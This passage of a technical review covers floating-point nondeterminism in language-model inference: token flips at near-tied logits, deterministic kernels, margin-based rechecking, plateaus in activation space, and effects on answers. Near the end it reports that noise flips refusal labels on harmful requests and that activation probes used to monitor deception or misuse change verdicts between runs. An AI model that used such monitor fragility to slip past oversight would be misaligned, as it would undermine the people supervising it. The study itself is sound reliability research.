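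Rounding can remove tiny input changes, but it doesn't remove the rounding differences between two GPUs. Those differences arise inside the network, and any difference that remains in a stored number is at least one rounding step in size. BF16 rounds away larger input changes than FP32 does, but it also produces larger differences between GPUs. A model can therefore give the same answer after a tiny input change and still give different answers on different hardware.

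### Less noise compared with no noise

Comparing more precise arithmetic, which reduces numerical noise, with identical arithmetic, which removes it, tests whether a small amount of noise is harmless. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Yuan et al., 2025) describes LayerCast, a method that increases precision. It stores the weights in BF16 but converts each weight matrix to FP32 just before using it, and does all calculations in FP32. When Yuan and colleagues tested it on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with different batch sizes and numbers of GPUs, accuracy on five maths and coding benchmarks was as stable as in full FP32, often with no or almost no variation.

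Stable accuracy doesn't require identical text, because two different solutions can both be correct. Cooper and colleagues compared the texts across three types of GPU. With LayerCast, some texts still diverged in 5 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, and the highest divergence rate was 0.51%. Converted to counts, the rates add up to nine problems out of about 6,100.

The noise under LayerCast was small but almost always present. Only 4.0% of the margins were identical in every bit between the A100 and the L40S, and only 2.3% between those GPUs and the H100. The outputs mostly agreed because the differences were too small to reverse a decision, and a benign regime should give zero flips under that condition. On the graduate-level science questions in GPQA, the reasoning model's remaining divergence began only after about 3,550 tokens, compared with an average of 145 in BF16, so a test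 that stopped after 1,000 tokens would have missed it.

Cooper and colleagues' own system, ReproFuse, also calculates in FP32 but makes every GPU add the terms in the same order. It follows four rules:

- It uses only the standard FP32 multiply-and-add instruction, whose result the floating-point standard defines exactly.
- It chooses how to divide up a matrix multiplication from the shape of the matrices alone. Ordinary tuning software picks whichever option runs fastest on the local GPU, and in their test it picked the same option on all three GPUs for only 3 of 9 shapes.
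- It adds subtotals in a fixed order. When they let the GPU add subtotals in order of arrival, 50 repeated runs gave 50 different results for most shapes.
- It calculates each request in the same way for every batch size from 1 to 64.

With these rules, the matrix multiplications gave bit-identical results on all three GPUs. The A100 and the L40S then produced identical logits for the Llama and Qwen models at essentially every position. Repeated runs on a single GPU matched at all 10 million positions compared.

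One problem still diverged. At one position in a Qwen3-4B maths solution, the top two logits tied exactly on the H100, but one led by 0.0000038 nats on the other two GPUs. Cooper and colleagues traced the difference to the first layer's attention calculation, which ReproFuse doesn't control. The GPUs' results there differed by about 0.00000006, and the difference grew through the network. The final answer was the same on all three GPUs.

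This flip fits the proportional relation. With the order of the matrix multiplications fixed, margins on the H100 still differed from those on the other GPUs by a median of 0.0000079 nats. If ρ is 0.1 per nat, a shift of that size causes about one flip in 2.5 million tokens. The experiment compared 3.4 million positions between the A100 and the L40S alone, so one flip in a comparison of similar size is unsurprising. No flip was possible where the logits were identical.

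ReproFuse guarantees exact agreement and was also 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast, which uses higher precision. ReproFuse was faster because it reads the weights as 16-bit numbers and converts them inside the processor. Cooper and colleagues have tested its guarantee only on Nvidia GPUs, whereas Zhu and colleagues also ran HEAL on an AMD processor. HEAL also needs no shared order of addition.

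### Flips by size of margin

It may still be possible to predict where flips will occur, even if they can't be ruled out everywhere. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty grouped 32,640 decisions of Qwen2.5-0.5B by their margin when the model processed each text alone. They then counted how many decisions in each group flipped when the text was processed in a batch of 32, using FP16.

| Margin (nats) | Decisions | Flips | Flip rate |
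|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.05 | 1,405 | 62 | 4.41% |
| 0.05 to 0.1 | 1,158 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.1 to 0.25 | 3,139 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 4,682 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.5 to 1 | 6,720 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 to 2 | 7,370 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 or more | 8,166 | 0 | 0% |

The 0.05-nat cutoff is a limit on the margin for one particular amount of noise, not a noise level below which flips stop. With the larger noise of BF16, decisions with larger margins can flip.

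Even for FP16, 0.05 nats isn't a strict limit. About one shift in a thousand was larger than 0.047 nats, and only downward shifts can cause a flip. The expected number of flips among the 1,158 decisions in the second group is therefore below 0.6, so finding none is weak evidence for a limit. The largest shift also differed between two Nvidia GPU types, 0.086 nats on one and 0.133 on the other, although their standard deviations were almost the same. An observed maximum depends on a few rare events and can easily be higher in the next test.

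### Checking only the close decisions

MarginGate, a system by Chu and colleagues, uses the margin to decide which tokens to recompute. The server first calculates each token as usual, in BF16 and as part of a batch. It keeps the token if the margin is at or above a threshold τ, and otherwise repeats the step with deterministic arithmetic. If the two tokens differ, the server outputs the deterministic one and replaces the keys and values stored for that position.

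If the server replaced only the visible token, the cache would still hold the rejected token's values, and the model would use them to compute later tokens. Earlier cache entries can stay as they are, since Chu and colleagues found no build-up of error before a flip.

They tried several thresholds on maths problems and recorded the lowest one at which every text matched the deterministic reference. The table compares the extra running time with that of LLM-42, an earlier system that checks every token.

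| Model | Threshold τ (nats) | Steps checked | Extra time, MarginGate | Extra time, LLM-42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1 | 4.90% | 9.3% | 69.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4 | 15.05% | 23.9% | 47.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 18.56% | 29.0% | 64.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8 | 29.15% | 49.8% | 50.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 16 | 49.50% | 84.5% | 72.0% |

MarginGate saves a lot of time for three of the models and almost none for Qwen2.5-7B. For the DeepSeek model, it checks half as many steps as LLM-42 but takes longer. One cause is that the prototype can't overwrite a single cache entry in existing serving software, so after each correction it has to regenerate from an earlier point.

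Most of the checks are needed to make the last few texts match. For Llama-3.1-8B, a threshold of 0.5 nats meant checking 4.14% of steps and made 97.5% of the texts match. At 2 nats, 1.7% of texts still differed, so a few decisions with margins above 2 nats must have flipped. Making all the texts match required a threshold of 4 nats and more than four times as many checks as at 0.5 nats.

The 2ε bound rules out flips when the margin is more than twice the largest possible change in any logit. Chu and colleagues estimated that change from a set of calibration texts, using the largest change they measured in any of the top 50 logits. Doubling it gave 1.81 nats for Llama-3.1-8B. If that had been the true worst case, a threshold of 2 would have caught every flip, but it missed some. For the DeepSeek model, the doubled maximum was 7.75 nats, but 2.5% of texts still differed at a threshold of 8.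 The bound is mathematically correct, but the calibration texts evidently missed some of the largest changes, or changes to tokens outside the top 50.

For the same reason, the thresholds in the table apply to the texts Chu and colleagues tested them on. A larger test could contain a decision that needs a higher threshold. They also ran two of the models on three other datasets with the same thresholds, but they report only running times, which don't show whether the outputs still matched.

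For differences between BF16 and FP16, Du and colleagues used a check that required much less computation, repeating only the final matrix multiplication in FP32 at near-ties. The check applied to 0.7% to 1.4% of steps and added less than 4% to the running time. It raised the share of identical outputs by up to 36 percentage points, depending on the model, but many outputs still differed.

The two formats reach the final multiplication with different activation vectors, and doing that one step more precisely can't remove the earlier difference. The benefit of using FP32 for that step disappeared in batches of eight or more. Extending FP32 into earlier layers lowered agreement, from 63% to 44% for TinyLlama, so more precision in part of a network doesn't necessarily bring two runs closer together. Running both formats side by side and using FP32 to settle disagreements made all outputs match,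 but took about twice the computation.

### Training a model to have fewer close decisions

Flips would also stop if every margin were larger than the largest shift. Scaling up all the logits doesn't help, as Du and colleagues confirmed in a test, because the noise grows by the same factor. The margins have to grow relative to the noise, which requires changing the model.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty did this with an extra term in the training loss:

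loss = cross-entropy + λ · max(0, *m* − *g*).

Cross-entropy, the usual loss, is low when the model gives the correct next token a high probability. The second term, a hinge penalty weighted by the constant λ, is zero when the margin *g* is at least *m* and grows as *g* falls further below *m*. The penalty uses the model's top two tokens, whether or not either is correct. An earlier version pushed up the correct token instead. That often raised a lower-ranked token until it almost tied with the top one, and the median margin fell from 1.125 to 0.625 nats.

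They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on school maths problems with three values of *m* and compared the results with ordinary fine-tuning. The table gives the number of flips in about 30,000 decisions, the margins at which they occurred, and the accuracy on 1,319 test problems.

| Training | Flips | Median margin at a flip (nats) | Largest margin at a flip (nats) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
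| Ordinary fine-tuning | 197 | 0.125 | 0.500 | 35.94% |
| *m* = 0.375 | 177 | 0.125 | 0.625 | 34.65% |
| *m* = 0.75 | 139 | 0.125 | 0.875 | 33.51% |
| *m* = 1.5 | 128 | 0.125 | 0.625 | 33.06% |

The strongest penalty cut flips by 35% and reduced the share of diverging texts from 53.8% to 38.1%, but it also lowered accuracy by 2.9 percentage points. The smallest penalty lowered accuracy by 1.3 points, a difference that chance could explain. Ordinary fine-tuning, which has no penalty, is already a strong baseline. In a separate test, it reduced flips by 22% compared with the original model because the model became more confident on the kind of text it had trained on.

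The remaining flips had the same median margin as before, because training made near-ties rarer but left the noise unchanged. With the strongest penalty, the 5th-percentile margin rose from 0.375 to 0.5 nats, so the density of small margins fell by about a quarter. This drop accounts for much of the reduction in flips.

A stronger penalty didn't create an empty interval either. In a sweep on encyclopedia text with the base version of the model, *m* = 3 removed 63% of the decisions with margins inside the usual noise range, but it raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, by 39.5%. Some positions in a text have several equally good continuations, and an accurate model has to give them similar scores.

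Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty set *m* to twice the 99.9th percentile of the noise and describe this as surviving the worst case. But one shift in a thousand is larger than the 99.9th percentile, or about 30 in 30,000 decisions. The percentile was 0.75 nats for this model, and one of the remaining flips occurred at a margin of 0.875.

The flip condition also doesn't require the doubling. Doubling would be right if the noise were measured on each logit separately, as in the 2ε bound. But here the noise was measured as the change in the margin itself, which already includes the movements of both logits, so a margin larger than 0.75 nats is enough to withstand a shift of 0.75 nats.

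Doubling may still be a good setting in practice. In the encyclopedia sweep, twice the percentile reduced close decisions more per unit of added perplexity than either the percentile itself or four times its value. A penalty discourages small margins without forbidding them, so setting the target above the required margin can help more decisions reach that margin. Four of the first six models tested did best at this setting. Two more models were then tested with the same ratio of noise to median margin, and the rule held for one and failed for the other.

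The benefit also did not extend from the maths problems used in training to Python programs, where a slightly larger share of texts diverged than after ordinary fine-tuning. The penalties did not reliably reduce the number of steps a system like MarginGate would have to check. To make every maths text match, it would have to check 8.0% of steps after ordinary fine-tuning, and 7.8%, 10.0% and 6.5% with the three penalties. The increase to 10.0% came from the single flip at 0.875 nats.

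## Flat regions and sensitive directions in activation space

When researchers disturb an activation by increasing amounts, all far larger than rounding error, the output often barely changes at first and then changes abruptly. They call the flat region around the original activation an activation plateau. This plateau resembles the noise threshold that Zhu and colleagues inferred, and it seems to conflict with a flip rate that falls only in proportion to the noise.

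### Rotating an activation

The usual experiment has five steps:

1. Run the model on a short text and record the residual stream vector a at an early layer, usually at the last token.
2. Choose a direction, remove the part of it that points along a, and scale the rest to length 1. Call the result u.
3. Replace a with a vector rotated by an angle α towards u.
4. Run the remaining layers and measure how far the output has moved from that of the unperturbed run.
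5. Repeat for many angles and plot the change in output against α.

The rotated vector is

a(α) = cos(α)·a + sin(α)·‖a‖·u.

The perturbed activation has the same length as the original activation *a* at every angle. With normalisation, a disturbance of the same size has less effect on a longer vector, so a perturbation that also changed the length would mix the effects of direction and length.

These perturbations are large compared with rounding error. A 40° rotation moves the activation by 68% of its length. Rounding to BF16 changes each entry by at most 0.4%, which rotates the vector by at most about 0.2°.

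### Plateaus in GPT-2 and larger models

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, perturbed the residual stream after the first layer of GPT-2 small by rotating it. They started from either real activations, which the model produced from web text, or random vectors drawn from a normal distribution. Around real activations, the KL divergence of the output barely changed until the rotation reached about 40°, but there was no such flat region around random vectors.

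The comparison with random vectors is essential because KL divergence grows with the square of a small change, so its curve starts out flat in any smooth network. If KL divergence grew with the square of the angle and reached 1 nat at 40°, it would be only 0.06 nats at 10°. The distance between two late-layer activation vectors is a better measure because it grows in proportion to a small change. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) used this distance because KL plots tended to obscure the plateaus. In the paper's plots, the plateau is a straight line with a low slope, so the output still responds to small perturbations, but weakly.

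Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, studied models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They moved a model's activation in a straight line from its value on one prompt to its value on another. In one pair, both prompts began "The house at the end of the street was". The first ended in "very", and the model's top prediction was "quiet". The second ended in "in", and the top prediction was "a". As the activation moved from the first prompt to the second, the output hardly changed, then changed sharply, then hardly changed again. The difference between the logits of the two predicted tokens changed in a similar way.

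Prompts with similar meanings, such as two ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", gave nearly straight lines. Janiak and colleagues conclude that similar prompts share a "stable region", while dissimilar prompts lie in separate ones. They scaled every curve to end at 1, so the curves don't show how large the total change was. The contrast between similar and dissimilar prompts was weaker in the larger Qwen2 models, possibly because those models distinguish even very similar texts.

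They then tested 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts. The jump was steeper in larger models and became steeper during training. In untrained models, the curves were nearly straight. GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models gave similar results to the Qwen2 and OLMo models in the main tests, but Gemma did not. This exception doesn't hold for the whole Gemma family, since Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) found plateaus in Gemma-2-9B in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*.

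The stable regions seem to be much larger than the regions in which a network is exactly or almost linear. Between two dissimilar prompts, hundreds or thousands of units in the last layer of Qwen2-0.5B changed sign, but the output usually jumped only once.

The jump tends to come about halfway to the target. In GPT-2, Giglemiani and colleagues found that the steepest change came after 52% of the distance on average, usually between 30% and 70%. They suggest that the model treats the smaller share of the mixture as noise. When the target was a random vector, the steepest change came later, at 65%.

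### Where plateaus arise

Plateaus form gradually across layers. In GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers, each layer flattens the plateaus a little and steepens the jump between them. The number of layers between the perturbation and the measurement matters most, although early layers contribute more than late ones. Small effects can add up. If each of 20 layers shrank a deviation by 10% relative to the distance between two regions, about 12% of it would remain.

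The feed-forward blocks appear to be responsible for the plateaus. Holding the output of every attention block in GPT-2 Large constant during the interpolation leaves the plateaus largely intact, while holding the feed-forward outputs constant removes them. The feed-forward blocks also respond most strongly to small changes at the point where the output jumps.

Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, also attribute the effect mainly to feed-forward layers. They rotated activations of Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B through a full circle and measured how far the output of one or more layers moved per degree. The output moved slowly near real activations and fastest about 90° away. They call the slow regions "attracting basins", but slow movement means only that the layers spread nearby activations apart less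 than they do elsewhere on the circle, not necessarily that they bring them closer together.

Across a single layer, Finlayson and colleagues found no significant difference in speed between real activations and random vectors with the same mean and covariance, so a low speed alone doesn't distinguish the two. They did find a difference when they measured the path between two activations across several layers. Two real activations usually had a fast-moving barrier between them, while two artificial ones usually shared a basin. A classifier using only the barrier's height scored between 0.938 and 0.996, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

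Artificial activations also became more like real ones as they passed through the network. At many layers they shrank in length while real activations grew moderately, but after more layers the artificial activations' growth rate approached that of real ones. Finlayson and colleagues interpret this as error correction spread over many layers.

They also tested whether the basins are useful for controlling a model's output. Adding a suitable vector to an activation can make Llama 3.1 8B continue an English text in Chinese. They compared the fixed strength that had worked best on other texts with a strength chosen for each token so that the activation landed at the slowest point of the neighbouring basin. On 10,000 tokens of web text, the share of clearly non-Chinese outputs was 8.2% with the fixed strength and 6.6% with the adjusted one. Choosing the best strength for each token with hindsight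 gave 3.9%. The basins therefore contain some information about where the output changes, but using them improves only modestly on a well-chosen fixed strength.

### Sensitive directions

A direction is sensitive if a relatively small perturbation along it changes the output. Heimersheim and Mendel reported that GPT-2 was more sensitive to perturbations towards another real activation than towards a random vector with similar statistics. They took this as a sign that the model responds most to its own features, which are directions that represent concepts such as a language or a grammatical tense.

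In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) found a flaw in this comparison. The direction from a starting activation to a target is the target minus the start, so moving along it also removes part of the original activation. When they used the difference between two other activations instead, the gap between real and matched random directions almost disappeared. Heimersheim then added a note to the 2024 report expressing less confidence in its result on sensitive directions. The correction doesn't affect in the same way the comparison between plateaus around real and random starting points.

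Lee and Heimersheim also found that random directions with the same covariance as real activations changed the output more than uniformly random ones. A direction can therefore appear special just because activations vary a lot along it. They also tested directions from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), networks trained to break an activation into a few active components from a large dictionary. All of these directions had more effect than uniformly random ones, but some had less than the covariance-matched random directions.

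### The argument that plateaus are error correction

The argument starts from superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than its activations have dimensions. If so, the feature directions can't all be at right angles, and reading one feature also picks up a little of the others, an error called interference. For example, two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have an overlap of about 1/64. If 30 features are active with strength 1, the reading for an inactive feature is typically off by √30/64, or about 0.09.

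The next premise is that networks also compute with features in this form, and that interference would build up over many layers unless something removed it. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, designed error-correction layers that keep this interference from building up when features are either on or off. With these layers, a network of width *d* can imitate a deep logical circuit of width about *d*^1.5. For *d* = 4,096, that is about 260,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Their construction shows that error correction is sufficient for such computation, but not that every trained language model needs it.

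Suppose a correction step sets feature readings below 0.5 to 0 and those above 0.5 to 1. Small perturbations then have no effect, which produces a plateau. A random perturbation of length L changes each reading by only about L/64, while one along a single feature changes that feature's reading by L, so it crosses the threshold at a much shorter length. A perturbation split equally between two features changes each reading by 0.71·L, so it has to be 1.41 times as long as a single-feature perturbation to cross the threshold. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim use the term "feature-specific error correction" for this greater sensitivity to single features than to mixtures.

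The evidence for the premises is uneven. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim describe the evidence for superposition as indirect, resting mainly on SAEs' success at finding interpretable directions. They describe the evidence for computation in superposition as only theoretical. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) describes a dispute over whether even small networks, trained to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons, learn to compute in superposition. Bhagat and colleagues argued that ordinary training on squared errors mostly finds a shortcut, while Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found that penalising the fourth power of the errors leads to genuine computation in superposition.

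### Testing single directions against mixtures

In their main experiment, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim rotated activations at layer 2 of Gemma-2-9B, measured the change at the second-to-last layer, and took the median over 30 short texts. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest rotation at which this median change exceeds a threshold. For each pair of directions, they set the threshold at half the smaller of the two maximum median changes, so that both directions would reach it.

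They then rotated the activation towards mixtures of the two directions. Let φ be the mixing angle, so that 0° is the first direction alone, 90° is the second alone and 45° is an equal mixture. If α1 and α2 are the plateau-breaking angles of the single directions and α(φ) is that of the mixture, they fitted the equation

(sin α(φ)·cos φ / sin α1)^p + (sin α(φ)·sin φ / sin α2)^p = 1.

This curve is called a superellipse, and its exponent p describes how the network responds to mixtures. At p = 2, with each direction scaled by its own plateau-breaking angle, the curve is a circle and a mixture breaks the plateau as easily as a single direction does. As p grows, the curve approaches a square, which corresponds to a separate threshold for each direction. For an equal mixture, the required perturbation grows by a factor of

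2^(1/2 − 1/p).

The table gives the fitted exponents and what they imply for an equal mixture, measured by the sine of the rotation angle.

| Directions | Mean p | 95% interval | Extra perturbation for an equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 | 6.2% |
| SAE | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 | 4.3% |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 | 3.3% |
| Random differences | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 | 0.8% |
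| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 | 0.5% |
| Uniformly random | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 | 0.5% |

The first three rows are candidates for features. Contrastive directions are average differences in activations between matched texts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". MELBO searches for directions with a large effect on later layers. The other rows are controls. The random differences are the strictest control because they are built like the contrastive directions but from randomly paired texts, so they have realistic statistics without a shared concept.

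An exponent above 2 matters because superposition involves more features than the activation has entries. If p = 2, the response depends on a quadratic function of the perturbation, which has at most as many independent sensitive directions as there are entries. A network that responds linearly also gives p = 2, since the squared length of its output change is quadratic in the perturbation. An exponent above 2 therefore reflects nonlinearity in the response at larger perturbations.

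The result for contrastive directions is fairly robust. It held in five other models, at different layers and thresholds, and with cosine distance or KL divergence as the output measure. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim gradually rotated the contrastive directions towards random ones, the exponent fell from about 2.4 to 2. The evidence for MELBO directions is weaker, because the interval for their exponent almost reaches 2, and the SAE result comes from one model.

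The effect is also small. If thresholds were fully separate, an equal mixture would need 41% more perturbation, but mixtures of contrastive directions needed about 6% more. This may be because contrastive directions only roughly match the true features. In a small artificial network with known features, the exponent was 3 to 3.4 for the true directions and 2.3 to 2.6 for directions whose overlap with them was about 0.8. This network had random weights and only two adjusted scaling factors, so it tests the method but doesn't show what training produces. Preliminary searches for directions with the highest exponents found some that didn't otherwise behave like features.

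### Other explanations for plateaus

Normalisation could contribute to the jump when experimenters move an activation in a straight line, because the line passes closer to the origin in the middle and the activation's direction changes faster there. But even between two activations of equal length at right angles, the direction changes only twice as fast at the midpoint as at the ends. Plateaus also appear when experimenters keep the length constant, and in a version of GPT-2 Large fine-tuned to work without normalisation. That version started from an ordinary model, so the result doesn't rule out a role for normalisation during the original training.

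Saturation is another possible explanation for the plateaus. Softmax and the functions inside feed-forward blocks have flat parts where changing the input hardly affects the output. But the architecture alone is not enough to produce plateaus, because Janiak and colleagues found nearly straight curves in untrained models, which contain the same functions and normalisation steps. Trained feed-forward blocks may well create plateaus through saturation, which would then be how the network removes errors.

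Some output measures, such as KL divergence, can exaggerate a plateau, but this exaggeration can't explain the flat stretches in distance curves or the difference between real and random starting points.

A general robustness unrelated to superposition is harder to rule out. A commenter on Heimersheim and Mendel's report argued that their results would follow if the model simply behaved correctly and represented concepts as directions. Heimersheim replied that some form of error correction still seemed necessary, though it need not involve superposition. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim mention a similar possibility, in which real activations lie on a lower-dimensional surface and the network moves nearby points back onto it. The exponents above 2 are evidence that networks treat some directions differently from mixtures of those directions, but they don't show why.

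### How near-ties flip on a plateau

On a plateau, the final activation vector stays close to its original value. But if the original vector gives the top two tokens almost equal logits, even a very small change can reverse their order. An early-layer activation can therefore lie in the middle of a wide plateau while the final-layer activation is close to the decision boundary.

Suppose two tokens share all the probability, with 50.25% and 49.75%, so one leads by 0.01 nats. A perturbation that shifts the margin by −0.02 nats swaps these probabilities and flips the decision, but the KL divergence is only 0.00005 nats. On a plot with a scale of several nats, the curve would look flat.

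A low KL divergence never rules out flips at near-ties. *When Is a Draft Accepted?* proves that its √(2·KL) threshold for the probability margin is nearly the best possible for small divergences, so a sharper test based on KL alone couldn't rule out these flips either.

Flips are rarer on a plateau but still happen, because the slope there is low but not zero. Suppose a rotation of 1° shifts margins by an average of 0.02 nats in a network with plateaus and by 0.2 nats in one without. If the density of margins near zero is 0.1 per nat in both, the flip rates are 0.1% and 1%. Halving the rotation halves both rates, because the flip rate is proportional to the margin shift with or without plateaus.

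Plateau experiments can easily miss these flips because they usually report an average or median over many texts. Cooper and colleagues found margins below 0.1 nats at only about 1% of positions, so a set of 30 texts would contain 0.3 such decisions on average.

Confident decisions are more likely to flip at the edge of a plateau, where the logit difference between the two prompts' predictions also jumps. The flip rate should therefore rise in proportion to the perturbation at first, as near-ties flip, and then faster once activations start to leave their plateaus. Recording the top token at every angle and grouping the decisions by their original margin would test this.

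## From a changed token to changed behaviour

A flip replaces one token, which may or may not matter to the person reading the answer. Researchers can compare a perturbed run with its reference run at four levels:

| Level | What counts as a change | What causes it |
|---|---|---|
| Token | A different token ranks first | A margin shift that exceeds the margin |
| Text | The two texts differ somewhere | One flip at any position |
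| Final answer | A different number, option or program result | A flip after which the solution ends differently |
| Disposition | Refusing instead of complying, or withholding effort instead of trying | A flip that turns the whole reply in another direction |

Under greedy decoding, a reply changes only if a token flips, but a flipped token may change only the wording. Suppose a maths solution contains the word "so", which leads "therefore" by 0.05 nats, and a final number that leads its closest alternative by 8 nats. A shift of 0.1 nats can replace "so" with "therefore", but changing the number would most likely take a much larger shift.

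*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) reports data on both texts and dispositions. Each model answered 876 harmful requests five times with greedy decoding, on a server that batched requests and had no settings to enforce determinism. Another language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged whether each reply refused, complied partially or complied fully.

| Share of requests | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
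|---|---|---|
| The five texts were not all identical | 26.6% | 82.4% |
| The five labels were not all the same | 5.1% | 9.2% |

Most requests whose five replies differed kept the same label. The label changes overstate how often the disposition changed, because the judge was inconsistent. For Qwen, the judge gave mixed labels to 9 of the 154 requests whose five replies were identical. If it was equally inconsistent on the other 722 requests, its inconsistency would account for about 42 of their 72 label changes. For Llama, it gave mixed labels to 1 of the 643 requests with identical replies, so most of Llama's label changes probably came from the model.

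### Accuracy and length on different hardware

Yuan and colleagues measured how hardware and batch size affect models' texts and final answers. They ran four models with greedy decoding on five maths and coding benchmarks, using every combination of GPU type (L40S or A100), GPU count (two or four) and batch size (8, 16 or 32). The table gives standard deviations across these 12 settings for AIME'24, a set of 30 competition maths problems. The first two models are reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering.

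| Model | Accuracy, BF16 (points) | Accuracy, FP16 (points) | Accuracy, FP32 (points) | Length, BF16 (tokens) | Length, FP32 (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 | 9,190 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 | 9,349 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 | 211 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 | 119 | 0 |

The paper's headline figures, a variation of up to 9% in accuracy and 9,000 tokens in length, are these standard deviations, so the highest and lowest values are further apart. With a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across 12 settings, the best and worst accuracy must differ by at least 17.5 points, or at least six problems on this benchmark.

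Tossing a coin for each of the 30 problems would give a standard deviation of 9.1 points, about the same as the highest figure in the table. However, a standard deviation calculated from 12 values is uncertain by about a fifth. The second reasoning model also varied more in FP16 than in BF16, although FP16 has less noise. The exact size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but the contrast with FP32 is clear.

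On MATH500, a larger benchmark with 500 problems, accuracy was much more stable than the generated texts. Over 90% of the texts from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B diverged between BF16 settings, but accuracy had a standard deviation of only 1.04 points, or about five problems. More answers than that may have changed, since newly correct answers offset newly wrong ones in the score. In FP32, 2.2% of the texts diverged and the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.12 points.

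Yuan and colleagues calculated the variation in length separately for each problem and then averaged it. If the problems vary independently, the average length over all 30 would still have a standard deviation of roughly 1,700 tokens. They point out that variation in length is a concern for research on shortening a model's reasoning, because the effect of a hardware change could be mistaken for an improvement.

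### Why long reasoning is more exposed

In these tests, the reasoning models could write up to 32,768 tokens and the other models up to 2,048. If about 1% of positions have margins below 0.1 nats, as Cooper and colleagues found, a 500-token answer contains about 5 of these near-ties and a 15,000-token answer about 150, so the longer answer is far more likely to diverge.

Yuan and colleagues also found that in reasoning models the top two tokens often have very similar probabilities, which would make near-ties more common per token as well. They suggest that rounding errors accumulate as the model writes, but Chu and colleagues found no build-up before the first flip, so the larger number of near-ties is a simpler explanation.

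The effect of a flip also depends on how much text follows it. After a flip early in a long solution, the model may switch to another method, get stuck in a loop, or correct a mistake before it answers. A flip in the final number changes the answer directly.

### Equal flip rates with different costs

Compressed copies of a model can differ greatly in accuracy even when their flip rates are nearly the same. Felicio compared two pruned copies of Gemma-3-4B on the school maths problems in GSM8K. Both had a KL divergence of 0.10 nats and nearly the same flip rate. One was made with magnitude pruning, which removes the weights closest to zero, and the other with Wanda, which also considers the size of the activations each weight multiplies. Magnitude pruning lowered accuracy by 33.3 percentage points, while Wanda raised it by 4.8.

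One possible explanation is that the two methods changed different tokens. Suppose each copy flips two tokens in a 200-token solution. The first copy writes "so" instead of "therefore" and "total" instead of "sum", while the second writes 84 instead of 48 and a minus sign instead of a plus. Both have a flip rate of 1%, but only the second is likely to get the answer wrong.

Teacher forcing can also hide a difference between the copies, because it returns each model to the original text after every flip. When a pruned model writes its own solution, it continues from its own mistakes, and one copy may recover from them better than the other. This comparison shows that a flip rate can't replace an accuracy test, but it is a single comparison on one model, so it doesn't show how common such large differences are.

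### Classifiers that read internal states

Some developers monitor language models with activation probes, small classifiers that use a model's internal activations to flag problems such as deception or misuse. A probe has its own decision boundary, so noise can change its classification even if the text stays the same. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) tested how often this happens in three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

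Khatri trained 768 probes to classify film reviews as positive or negative and text messages as spam or not. The models continued each review or message with greedy decoding. Khatri measured how often the classifications changed by applying the same probe to two runs that differed in batch size, number format or both. The table separates texts whose tokens matched between runs at every recorded position from texts whose tokens differed at one or more.

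| Position the probe read | All texts | Matching tokens | Diverging tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the prompt | 0.08% | 0.07% | 0.11% |
| 5th generated token | 0.87% | 0.12% | 3.75% |
| 10th generated token | 1.64% | 0.13% | 7.48% |
| 20th generated token | 2.76% | 0.15% | 12.87% |

The rise in the last column probably comes mostly from more texts having diverged, rather than from divergence becoming more harmful over time. The column includes texts that had not yet diverged at the earlier positions, and only 33% of these texts differed by the 5th token. If the others flipped at the same low rate as matching texts, the rate among those that already differed was about 11%, close to the 12.87% at the 20th token. At the 20th token, the rate for diverged texts was between 12.5% and 15.8% for every type of perturbation.

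At the end of the prompt, changing the batch size in BF16 flipped 0.14% of the probes' verdicts but 2.1% of the model's next tokens. Khatri attributes this 15-fold difference to margins, since a probe chooses between two well-separated classes, while a language model chooses among about 100,000 tokens, and the top candidates are often nearly tied. Changing only the batch size in FP32 flipped no tokens or verdicts.

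Most of the changed verdicts were not visible in the accuracy figures. At the 20th token, accuracy changed by an average of only 0.31 percentage points, although 2.76% of verdicts changed, because about as many changed in one direction as in the other. Khatri expects safety probes to be more sensitive than these probes because they must handle harder cases with smaller margins.

### Sampling and the random draw

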